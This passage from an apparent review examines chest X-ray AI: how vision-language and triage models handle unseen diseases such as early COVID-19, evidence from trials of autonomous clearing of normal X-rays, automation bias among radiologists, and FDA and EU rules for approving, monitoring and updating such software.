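The models' performance fell more when the patients changed from adults to children than when the country changed. The average AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.81 in Chinese adults to 0.57 in Chinese children. CheXzero dropped from 0.79 to 0.53 and MAVL from 0.95 to 0.81, while ResNet, trained only on labels, dropped from 0.95 to 0.91. Being able to describe a disease in words evidently didn't keep the models from doing worse on an unfamiliar kind of patient.

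### A disease that has no name yet

In December 2019, COVID-19 had no name that anyone could type into a model. Even after it was named, a text encoder trained on older reports could not have linked the name to an image, because none of those reports used it. The same is true of any disease that doctors have not yet described.

A disease the model was never trained on may still produce findings that have names. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *MedKLIP* around this idea. During training, their software replaces each disease name with a description, so "pneumonia" becomes a lung condition that can appear with opacities and effusion. Other diseases share many of these attributes, and a user can describe an unfamiliar disease in the same terms. Descriptions can also help with known diseases. According to *KPL* (2025), a category name alone often doesn't adequately represent a class in medical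 images.

Wang and colleagues tested MedCLIP on COVID-19. Its training data had no images of the disease, so they wrote prompts from a published description of how it looks on X-rays: hazy opacities or consolidation near the outer edge of the lungs, mostly in the middle and lower parts. On 3,000 X-rays, 49% of them from COVID-19 patients, versions of MedCLIP were right 79% to 85% of the time. CLIP, a general model trained on images and captions from the internet, was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

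The 85% result would be remarkable if the patients without COVID-19 had other kinds of pneumonia, but if most were healthy, a prompt for almost any opacity would have worked well. In either case, a high score means only that the X-ray matches the description.

The description also came from doctors who had already examined COVID-19 patients. The liver-scan method of Hou and colleagues, which combines findings by a written rule, also requires prior knowledge of the disease. A vision-language model could be useful soon after doctors see the first cases. If a doctor noticed the same odd pattern in several patients, she could describe it and search the hospital's archive for similar X-rays without waiting for a labeled training set. She would still need a laboratory test or other clinical evidence to tell which of the matching patients had the new disease. Even a precise description might fail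 if no radiologist had ever reported the pattern, because the model would not have learned to match those words to an X-ray.

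## What clinical studies show about clearing normal X-rays

A doctor can notice an odd pattern across several patients only if somebody looks at their X-rays. Hospitals can use an abnormality score in two ways. In prioritisation, software moves the X-rays with the highest scores to the front of the queue, and radiologists still read every X-ray. In autonomous clearing, software reports any X-ray that scores below a threshold as normal, without a radiologist reading it.

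Giving a new disease a low score does more harm when the software clears X-rays than when it only sorts them. In a queue of 200, the patient's X-ray might drop from an average position of about 100 to the end, which doubles the wait, but a radiologist still sees it eventually. In a real hospital, new X-rays keep arriving, so a low-scoring one could wait much longer unless the hospital sets a limit. With clearing, the patient goes home with a normal report, and the error is discovered only if the symptoms lead to another test. The software may also clear most other patients with the disease for the same reason, so radiologists would have little chance of noticing a cluster.

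A clinic in Singapore has used AI to triage chest X-rays since January 2025, according to *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. If the software marks an X-ray as normal, the patient's doctor can act on that result at once, but a radiologist still reports on the image by the following day.

### The Google simulation

Nabulsi and colleagues simulated both uses. To simulate prioritisation, they drew 200 X-rays at random from a test set and compared reading them in random order with reading them from the highest score to the lowest. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of their six test sets. Sorting by score cut the average waiting time for abnormal cases by 21 to 28% on the TB sets and by 8 to 13% on the COVID-19 sets.

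The difference between the diseases follows from the AUC and the mix of patients. In random order, an X-ray showing the disease waits behind half of the X-rays without it, on average. In sorted order, it waits only behind those that score higher, and their share is 1 − AUC. The average number of places gained is therefore

$$\text{places gained} = \text{X-rays without the disease} \times (\text{AUC} - 0.5).$$

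The table applies this formula to the published AUCs and case numbers:

| Test set | X-rays without the disease, per 200 | AUC | Places gained | As a share of the whole queue | As a share of the average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen (TB) | 96 | 0.95 | 43 | 22% | 43% |
| Montgomery (TB) | 120 | 0.97 | 57 | 28% | 56% |
| Chicago, first hospital (COVID-19) | 136 | 0.68 | 24 | 12% | 24% |
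| Chicago, second hospital (COVID-19) | 104 | 0.65 | 16 | 8% | 16% |

The researchers seem to have divided the time saved by the time needed to read all 200 images, not by the average wait, because that calculation nearly reproduces the published percentages. If so, patients' average wait fell by about twice the published percentages. The match isn't perfect, because the calculation gives 13% for the American set of general abnormalities, while the published range for the two general sets starts at 8%.

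The match also suggests that "abnormal" meant "has COVID-19" in the Chicago simulations. If so, moving a patient with a large effusion ahead of one with COVID-19 would have counted as a delay, though a hospital might well want that order.

The simulation rests on several assumptions:

- Every X-ray takes the same time to read. When the researchers assumed that abnormal ones take longer, the saving shrank.
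- Radiologists reach the same diagnosis whatever the order. In practice, a radiologist who knows that the last 50 images have low scores may read them less carefully.
- All abnormal X-rays are equally urgent.
- All 200 images are there at the start, and no others arrive.
- Without the software, the order is random. Many hospitals already read emergency patients' X-rays first.

Nabulsi and colleagues call clearing an extreme use case. In their simulation, radiologists read only the images the model flagged. This reduced the number they read by about 40% on the TB sets, but by only 5 to 10% on the COVID-19 sets, where the threshold was so low that the model cleared very few X-rays. The researchers tested whether radiologists working with the model did worse than radiologists alone by more than 5%. That margin is wide for software that works without supervision, since it could allow up to five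 extra misses in every 100 abnormal X-rays.

### Prioritisation in a randomised trial

Faster reading doesn't necessarily lead to faster treatment. In an earlier simulation described by RSNA, prioritisation cut the average wait for a radiologist's opinion on critical findings from 11.2 days to 2.7. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested prioritisation on real patients at five trusts (hospital groups) in England's National Health Service (NHS). The study switched prioritisation on or off at random by day and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors.

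With prioritisation, the median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, which was not a statistically significant difference. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to report on X-rays immediately and arrange the next tests. The result may not apply where X-rays wait weeks for a report, or to emergencies such as a pneumothorax, where a few hours matter.

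The trial also provides some evidence about using software to clear X-rays. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, and the software had found nothing abnormal on the X-rays of 55 of them. The human reader had reported an abnormality in 22 of those 55. These 22 patients waited a median of 50 days for a diagnosis, compared with 177 days for the other 33, whose X-rays the reader had also called normal. If the hospitals had cleared every X-ray on which the software found nothing, the 22 patients might have waited much longer. A hospital that wanted to clear X-rays would normally choose a more cautious threshold, so 22 is probably too high an estimate of the harm.

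### Clearing software in Danish hospitals

Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), tested a commercial product designed to clear normal X-rays. They collected consecutive X-rays from January 2020 for 1,529 adults at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Chest radiologists provided the reference standard without seeing the software's results.

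The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal ones, or 28%. Those 120 made up only 7.8% of all the X-rays, because most patients had something abnormal. The share was 11.6% among outpatients.

The software cleared 130 X-rays, so about 1 in 13 of its normal reports would have been wrong. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), nine of the ten misses were unremarkable findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth was a faint pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain, which a CT scan revealed five hours later. The hospital's radiologist had also called that X-ray normal.

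The hospitals' own reports had a lower sensitivity than the software, at 72.3%, but their specificity was 91.8%, compared with the software's 28%, so the difference in sensitivity doesn't make the software a better reader. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* quotes the researchers' warning that the comparison is not meaningful, because a radiologist has to avoid false alarms as well as misses. The hospitals also don't routinely report unremarkable findings, which accounted for 190 of the reports' 299 misses.

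In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), Plesner's group examined where to set the threshold, using a different product. The 1,961 X-rays came from four Danish hospitals in the first 12 days of January 2020, so the two studies may share some patients. This time the researchers counted X-rays with only unremarkable findings as normal, which left 1,231 abnormal and 730 normal. The last two columns of the table are calculations from the published rates:

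| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared | Abnormal share of all cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | about 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | about 25 | 6% |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal X-rays but misses about 11 more abnormal ones. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more normal X-rays and misses about 12 more abnormal ones. The researchers appear to have set the thresholds for these sensitivities on the same images they used to measure performance, so a hospital using one of the thresholds might not get the same sensitivity on new patients.

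RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) describes a barely visible rib fracture in a 49-year-old woman that was missed at every threshold, so it must be the single miss at 99.9%. The fracture was also missing from the radiologist's report.

The researchers also compared how serious the misses were. They set the software's sensitivity to 87.2% to match the hospitals' reports, so each missed 158 of the 1,231 abnormal X-rays. A chest radiologist then graded every miss without knowing whether it came from the software or a report. A miss was critical if the finding would have made the radiologist phone the referring doctor at once, check the patient's file or ask for follow-up imaging. The software had 27 critical misses (17% of its misses) and the reports had 14 (9%). The published figures of 2.2% and 1.1% are shares of all the abnormal X-rays.

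Plesner's explanation is that radiologists use the patient's symptoms to interpret an X-ray, and the software doesn't have that information. Software that replaces a radiologist therefore needs a higher sensitivity than the radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, the software had no more critical misses than the reports once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

Unlike the Google model, the product calculates a score for each of 85 findings that would need attention, scales the scores, and uses the highest as its overall score. It is therefore a fixed-list model that produces an abnormality score. If a new disease doesn't raise any of the 85 scores, the software will clear the X-ray, even if the lungs look abnormal.

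### The NHS silent trial

The largest of these clearing studies used the same product line, which AuntMinnie identifies as Annalise Enterprise CXR. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version on 63,083 X-rays of adults at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. In this silent trial, the software processed X-rays as they came in but did not influence patients' care, and radiologists reported every image as usual. The researchers used language-processing software to classify the reports as normal or abnormal, then compared these classifications with the AI's results.

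The AI called 12,422 X-rays normal, about 20% of the total. Its sensitivity was 97%, its specificity 35%, its PPV 57% and its NPV 94%. These rates imply roughly the following numbers:

| | Report abnormal | Report normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI abnormal | 28,900 | 21,800 | 50,661 |
| AI normal | 750 | 11,700 | 12,422 |
| Total | 29,600 | 33,500 | 63,083 |

The AI apparently missed about 750 abnormal X-rays, but experts who reviewed the disagreements found that most were not serious errors. In 412 cases, the language software had misread the report. If all 412 were among the 750, about 340 real disagreements remained. The experts judged 31 of them clinically significant misses.

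Storey and colleagues put the rate of clinically significant misses at 0.05%, or 31 of 63,083 X-rays. That total includes about 50,000 X-rays that the AI flagged and a radiologist would have read anyway. Among the X-rays the AI would have cleared, the rate is 0.25%, or about 1 in 400, which is the more relevant figure for a patient who receives an automatic normal report. A hospital deciding whether to use the software also needs to know that the misses affected 31 patients in a year across the five sites.

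Most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapping lesions. An X-ray flattens the chest into a single image, so a small lesion behind a rib or the heart adds little white to an area that is already white. The pneumonia and rib fracture missed in the Danish study were also faint. In the lung cancer trial, Woznitza and colleagues had experts review 26,505 of the 28,261 X-rays on which another company's software and the readers disagreed about at least one finding. Within that group, the software's sensitivity was 85% for opacities, 52% for an enlarged hilum, and 29% for a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs. The hilum and mediastinum both contain several overlapping structures. The Google model had also been weaker on the hilum than on effusions.

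A radiologist had found something on all 31 X-rays the software missed, because an X-ray counted as missed only if the radiologist's report called it abnormal. Abnormalities that both the radiologist and the software overlooked are harder to count. Storey and colleagues describe expert review only for cases where the AI and the report disagreed, so an X-ray with a cancer that both overlooked would count as one of the 11,700 correctly cleared. The Danish patient with pneumonia would also have counted as correctly cleared under this design. Later diagnoses could reveal such cases, as they did for the 33 lung cancer patients whose X-rays both the reader and the software had called normal.

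Two other studies had broadly similar results. In *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs*, software cleared about a fifth of 14,057 outpatient X-rays and missed significant findings in 0.06% of all cases, or about 0.3% of those it cleared. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) examined software that two trusts were already using to support decisions. It also classified 20% of X-rays as normal with high confidence. The researchers found 36 errors, a rate of 0.77%, and judged none clinically significant.

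A 2026 review, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, concludes that such software can safely sort X-rays, with an average sensitivity of up to 97.8%, and can identify over 40% of normal ones. It also reports that few studies have tested the software under real-world conditions. The silent trial adds some real-world evidence of the software's accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when patients and doctors act on its reports.

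### The rule of three

None of these studies withheld a disease from training, so none tested the software on an unseen disease. They used patients who came to the hospital, most of whom had conditions that a company could easily have included in its training data. The images in both Danish studies date from January 2020, before Denmark confirmed its first case of COVID-19.

Even for known diseases, a record without misses proves less than it seems to. Suppose the software misses a share *r* of patients with a certain disease. The probability that it misses none of *n* independent patients is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one that makes this probability 5%:

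$$(1 - r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the statistical rule of three, if a study finds no misses among 30 patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300 patients, that limit falls to about 1%. The rule is inaccurate for very small samples, but the exact formula still works, and it shows that with no misses among three patients, the miss rate could be as high as 63%.

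About 29,600 X-rays in the NHS trial had an abnormal report. A disease that caused one in 1,000 of these abnormalities would account for about 30 cases. Even if the AI had flagged all 30, it could still miss up to a tenth of patients with that disease. A disease that caused one in 10,000 would account for about three cases, too few to show much about how often the AI misses it.

A disease that has not yet appeared contributes no cases, so *n* = 0 and the probability of a perfect record is 1 for every value of *r*. The record therefore gives no evidence about how many patients with that disease the software would catch.

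A problem would also be slow to show up in the overall figures. Suppose 100 patients with a new disease had come to the five sites during the trial, and the AI had cleared all their X-rays. Its sensitivity would still have been 97%. The number of clinically significant misses would have risen from 31 to 131, but only if the radiologists had recognised those X-rays as abnormal and experts had reviewed them.

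There is still some indirect evidence that clearing software would flag an unfamiliar disease if it causes large opacities. The software is cautious, and in the NHS trial it flagged 65% of the X-rays that radiologists called normal. To clear an X-ray with large opacities, it would have to rate that X-ray as more normal than most normal ones. CheXseen also found that a model trained on three kinds of abnormality detected others fairly well. The greater risk is a disease whose early signs are faint or hidden behind the heart, because the software already misses known diseases that look like that.

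Researchers could test this directly by taking clearing software that had never been trained on COVID-19 images, keeping the threshold it used in January 2020, and running it on X-rays from the same Danish hospitals that spring. They would then count the COVID-19 patients it cleared even though a radiologist could see something wrong on the X-ray.

### How readers respond to a "normal" label

As a safeguard, a hospital could have a radiologist quickly check every X-ray the software calls normal. A silent trial can't show how well this works, because its readers don't see the software's output. Experiments suggest that seeing a "normal" label makes people more likely to miss disease.

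Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI results in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray came with a "normal" or "abnormal" label that they believed came from an AI program. The researchers had chosen the labels themselves and had deliberately marked four of the cancers as normal.

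Without the labels, the radiologists missed those four cancers 2.7% of the time. With the wrong labels, they missed them 33% of the time when they believed the AI result would stay in the patient's file, and 27% when they believed it would be deleted. The miss rate was 21% when the program also drew a box around the suspicious area on X-rays it called abnormal. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved effort on those images and left the radiologists more attention for the rest.

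These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only 20 readings by five radiologists. The session without AI always came first, and nobody's health depended on the answers. Cancers are also far rarer in a real clinic than in this test, which could make radiologists more willing to accept a "normal" label. Even so, the radiologists caught at least two-thirds of the cancers on X-rays labeled normal, which nobody would have looked at under autonomous clearing.

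A later experiment on mammograms found a similar effect with a real commercial product. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that on cancers the software missed, ten readers had a median sensitivity of 71% without AI and 39% when they could see its output. Eye tracking showed that they examined those images slightly less closely with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. But on images where the software raised false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% with AI, so they were not simply following it. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, false alarms made the radiologists less accurate.

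Both experiments focused on cases where the AI was wrong. The AI is usually right in ordinary use, so the effect on overall accuracy should be smaller. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a test in Munich in which five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients, once without AI and once with each of four commercial products. None of the products consistently improved accuracy. Three of the five radiologists read significantly faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

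The experiments with wrong labels used cancers, which the readers knew how to recognise. A radiologist who sees the first patients with a new disease doesn't know its pattern, so a wrong label may more easily persuade them that the X-ray is normal. A hospital could avoid this influence by showing the software's result only after the radiologist has recorded an opinion. But that would save no reading time, and saving time is the main reason for clearing X-rays automatically.

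## How new diseases are handled in approval and monitoring

The use a regulator has approved determines whether a hospital may clear X-rays automatically or must have a doctor read each one. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually clears chest X-ray software through the 510(k) process, in which a company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Each clearance includes a short statement, called the indications for use, of what the software looks for, in which patients, and how doctors may use the result.

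### Approval for a list of findings

The FDA cleared ChestView US, made by the French company Gleamer, to draw boxes around four kinds of finding: nodules, consolidation, abnormalities of the space around the lung, and abnormalities of the mediastinum or hilum (FDA, 2025). The patient must be an adult who has symptoms or is suspected of having one of these findings, and the software doesn't replace the radiologist or emergency doctor who reads the X-ray.

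The list contains no diseases, so the software could mark the lungs of a patient with a new disease without going beyond its approved use. COVID-19 would have matched the list only partly, because it often causes hazy opacities, which may not fit the definition Gleamer used to develop its consolidation category.

If the software finds nothing, it prints "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest) and the list of findings it covers. This doesn't mean the X-ray is normal, and a doctor who reads it that way could miss a disease outside the list. The software prints "OUT OF SCOPE" if an exam falls outside the indications for use or lacks necessary information. This check could exclude a child's X-ray from analysis, but nothing in the FDA's description suggests that it detects unfamiliar diseases, as some out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to do.

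In September 2026, the US company DeepHealth received FDA clearance for Chest XRay. The product uses a foundation model trained on many chest X-rays, but according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), it detects the same four categories as ChestView US. AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth secures FDA clearance, CE marking for neuro, prostate AI* mentions that DeepHealth has acquired Gleamer, so Chest XRay is probably the successor to ChestView US. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, describes the approved use as adjunctive, meaning the software assists a doctor.

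The foundation model may have learned features of many other diseases, but a hospital can't rely on them, because the product reports only four categories. DeepHealth says the model should speed up the development of further findings. Gleamer's clearance is a rough guide to what adding them involves. FDA compared ChestView US with Aorta-CAD, which marks only a calcified or widened aorta, and accepted that both had the same intended use of pointing doctors to suspicious regions. Gleamer still had to submit test results for each of its four categories, from 3,884 cases, which a company couldn't do for a disease with no confirmed cases.

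Some products have a broader list. FDA (2026) cleared qXR-Detect, from the Indian company Qure.ai, for six categories, including "other", which seems to leave room for a new disease. The software had an AUC of 0.915 for "other", but three readers set the reference standard by marking the images. The figure therefore covers findings they already considered suspicious, and FDA's document doesn't list them. In a test with 18 doctors and 301 X-rays, the software helped less with "other" than with most categories. A combined score for detecting and locating findings rose from 0.80 to 0.83 for "other" and from 0.71 to 0.81 for bone.

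Triage software can also be limited to a fixed list of findings. AuntMinnie's *Bering gets FDA nod for AI chest x-ray software* describes a product that alerts staff to "prespecified suspected findings". A patient whose disease causes none of these findings would stay in the ordinary queue.

### A designation is not a clearance

In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given a breakthrough device designation to First Read, which drafts the text of chest X-ray reports. Aidoc states in a footnote that First Read is for investigational use only and that the FDA has neither cleared nor approved it (Aidoc, 2026).

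A Breakthrough Device designation gives a company more contact with FDA during development and a faster review later. To qualify, a device must offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition. It must still meet the usual standards before it can be sold. According to FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program*, the agency had granted 1,320 designations by June 30, 2026, and 210 of the designated devices (16%) had received marketing authorisation. Many of the other designations are recent, and those devices may still be authorised.

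FDA generally can't reveal a designation before it authorises the product, so the public evidence for First Read's designation comes from Aidoc. FDA's list of authorised breakthrough devices includes an Aidoc product for triaging CT scans, dated January 2026. This appears to be the product Aidoc says received a designation in September 2025, so authorisation can follow designation within months.

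The designation also covers far fewer findings than the product. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that First Read should draft text on more than 100 findings, while Aidoc's footnote limits the designation to four life-threatening ones. A fluent draft that omits an unfamiliar pattern might influence a radiologist as the false "normal" labels did in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment. Aidoc names automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as a known risk of such tools.

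Other companies are developing similar products. Harrison.ai, which makes the Annalise software, announced that its report-drafting tool had received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology*, 2026).

### Normal reports without a radiologist

In Europe, a company can sell software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for such a product, ChestLink, in 2022. The mark is the certification needed for sale in the European Union (EU). The company states the product's intended purpose, and an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence for it. DeepHealth's software also has a CE mark, so a hospital can't tell from the mark alone whether it may use a product without a radiologist and has to check the intended purpose.

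The two kinds of approval have different consequences for a new disease. If ChestView US reports none of its four findings, that report can be true even when the patient has a serious new disease. A report that the same patient's X-ray is normal would be false, because it implies that nothing else is wrong. When software issues this broader report, no doctor checks the image, and the developers can support the report only with tests on known diseases.

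### What a hospital can monitor

Once the software is running, a hospital can track the share of X-rays the software flags, the distribution of its scores, image quality, and how well its results agree with later diagnoses. A new disease could go unnoticed in some of these measures for years.

Suppose a model normally flags 30% of X-rays. A new disease then affects 1% of patients, and the model flags half of them. The flag rate becomes

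$$0.99 \times 0.30 + 0.01 \times 0.50 = 0.302.$$

The share of X-rays flagged rises by only 0.2 percentage points, because the model would have flagged 30% of these patients anyway. At a hospital that takes 200 X-rays a day, the daily average rises from 60 flags to 60.4, while chance alone typically moves the daily count by 6 or 7 in either direction.

The hospital can average over more days to reduce the effect of chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change Δ in a flag rate *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

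$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, p\,(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

X-rays. For the hospital in the example, this gives:

| Patients with the new disease | Flag rate | X-rays needed | Time at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30.2% | 412,000 | 5.6 years |
| 5% | 31.0% | 16,500 | 12 weeks |
| 20% | 34.0% | 1,030 | 5 days |

The flag rate therefore reveals an outbreak only once it is large, when doctors would already know about it. These times are also optimistic because they assume nothing else changes. An ordinary flu season could easily move the rate by more than 0.2 points. A disease the model flags in exactly 30% of patients would never change the rate. If the model cleared every patient with the disease, the rate would fall by only 0.3 points.

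Tracking a smaller group of patients can reveal a new disease sooner. Suppose the two patients a day with the new disease are both among ten who come to the emergency department with a fever, so they make up 20% of that group. If the group's usual flag rate is also 30%, the hospital needs the same 1,030 X-rays, which take 103 days to collect instead of 5.6 years. This works only if the hospital happens to track a group in which the new disease is common.

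The distribution of scores contains more information than the flag rate because it also covers the X-rays below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and 2% of X-rays normally score between 0.40 and 0.45. If every patient with the new disease scores in that range, the model flags none of them, but the share of X-rays in the range rises from 2% to about 3%. The hospital could detect that rise after about 1,600 X-rays, or eight days. Scores for a real disease would probably be more spread out, which would make the change harder to detect. A hospital that tests 20 ranges at once at the 5% significance level would also get, on average, about one false alarm each time.

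New scanners and processing software can also change the scores. A hospital can often identify these causes by comparing machines, because a scanner problem usually starts on one date and affects one machine, while a disease should appear in patients scanned on all of them.

Image-quality checks help with this kind of comparison, mainly by ruling out a technical cause when the scores change. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents tools that combine traditional and AI methods, developed and tested with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Such checks are less useful for detecting a new disease, which doesn't make an X-ray blurry or badly exposed and so would not directly change the quality measures. It could change them indirectly once many patients were too ill to stand and staff took more X-rays at the bedside, but by then the hospital would have noticed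 the patients.

Later diagnoses are the best way to find patients whom the software wrongly cleared. In the example, the model clears one patient with the new disease each day. If a third of these patients came back with pneumonia, the hospital would see two or three extra cases a week. It could notice the increase within a month if pneumonia is normally rare among patients with a "normal" result. The hospital would need only a record linking the second visit to the first X-ray, not a test for the new disease. For a slower disease, the delay could be much longer, as it was in the NHS lung cancer trial for patients whose X-rays both the software and the reader had called normal.

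A radiologist's report gives an earlier comparison, often within a day, but automatically cleared X-rays don't get one. The hospital could ask radiologists to read a random sample of them. The model in the example clears about 140 X-rays a day, so a 5% sample is seven images, which would include a patient with the new disease about once every 20 days. Radiologists would see one such patient a day among the flagged X-rays, so they might notice an odd pattern there first. The sample would be much more important if the model flagged none of these patients.

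### Changes from year to year

A model's performance can also vary over time without any new disease. In *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration*, Chandrashekar, Goethert and colleagues (2026) took a network trained on the Boston MIMIC-CXR collection and tested it on X-rays of US veterans. They observed little effect from the change of population for all of its 14 labels except an enlarged outline of the heart and mediastinum. When they compared groups of patients by age, sex and year of examination, performance varied most with the year.

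This result suggests that a hospital should keep checking a model that did well when it was installed. It doesn't show what changed between the years, which could be the equipment, the patients or the way radiologists worded their reports. The wording matters because the researchers used software to extract the reference labels from those reports, and the AUC differed notably between models that used two such programs. An apparent change in accuracy can therefore come from the reference labels, and a hospital that compares its model with reports could have the same problem.

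### Changing a model or its threshold

If monitoring reveals a problem, the hospital usually can't retrain the software itself. Under US rules, the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) submission for a major change in intended use or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model to detect a new disease could easily require a new submission.

A company can avoid some of these submissions by getting approval for its updates in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2025) recommends that such a plan describe the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their possible effects. FDA reviews the plan together with the product. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a plan can cover changes that improve accuracy or concern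 a particular group of patients, and that updates can be automatic or manual and apply to all sites or only some. Changes must stay within the intended use and, generally, the indications for use. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the December 2024 version of the guidance left some room for changes to the indications.

The plan that FDA cleared for qXR-Detect shows how a model could be updated in an outbreak. It allows Qure.ai to retrain the model on new X-rays or replace one part of the network with a newer design. The software may not keep learning by itself in hospitals. Before each release, the company must compare the new version with the old one on a fixed test set, and performance must not get worse in any of the six categories. The update then goes to all users, with revised instructions.

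Under this plan, Qure.ai could probably add X-rays of a new disease to the training data and mark their opacities as "lung", an existing category. But the plan refers to new data from different parts of the United States, so images from an outbreak abroad might not qualify. And if the test set contains no patients with the new disease, a retrained model could pass without getting any better at detecting it.

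The plan doesn't allow new outputs, such as a box labelled with the disease's name. It also doesn't list a change of threshold as a separate update. The Google researchers could use 200 local X-rays to choose a threshold because theirs was a research model, but a company with a commercial product would have to judge whether a new threshold was a significant enough change to need a new submission. In a declared public health emergency, FDA can temporarily authorise products on less evidence than it normally requires.

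The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar rule. Once a notified body has certified a product's technical documentation, the company needs that body's approval for changes that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The EU's AI Act, whose obligations for medical devices have not yet taken effect, also allows for planned updates by not counting a change as a "substantial modification" if the company planned for it in the original assessment.

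Hospitals can change the threshold if the manufacturer has already tested several and lets users choose between them. A European hospital that used any other threshold could take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change might affect the product's compliance with the regulation. In the first weeks of an outbreak, hospitals would usually find it simpler to stop clearing X-rays automatically and have radiologists read them all.
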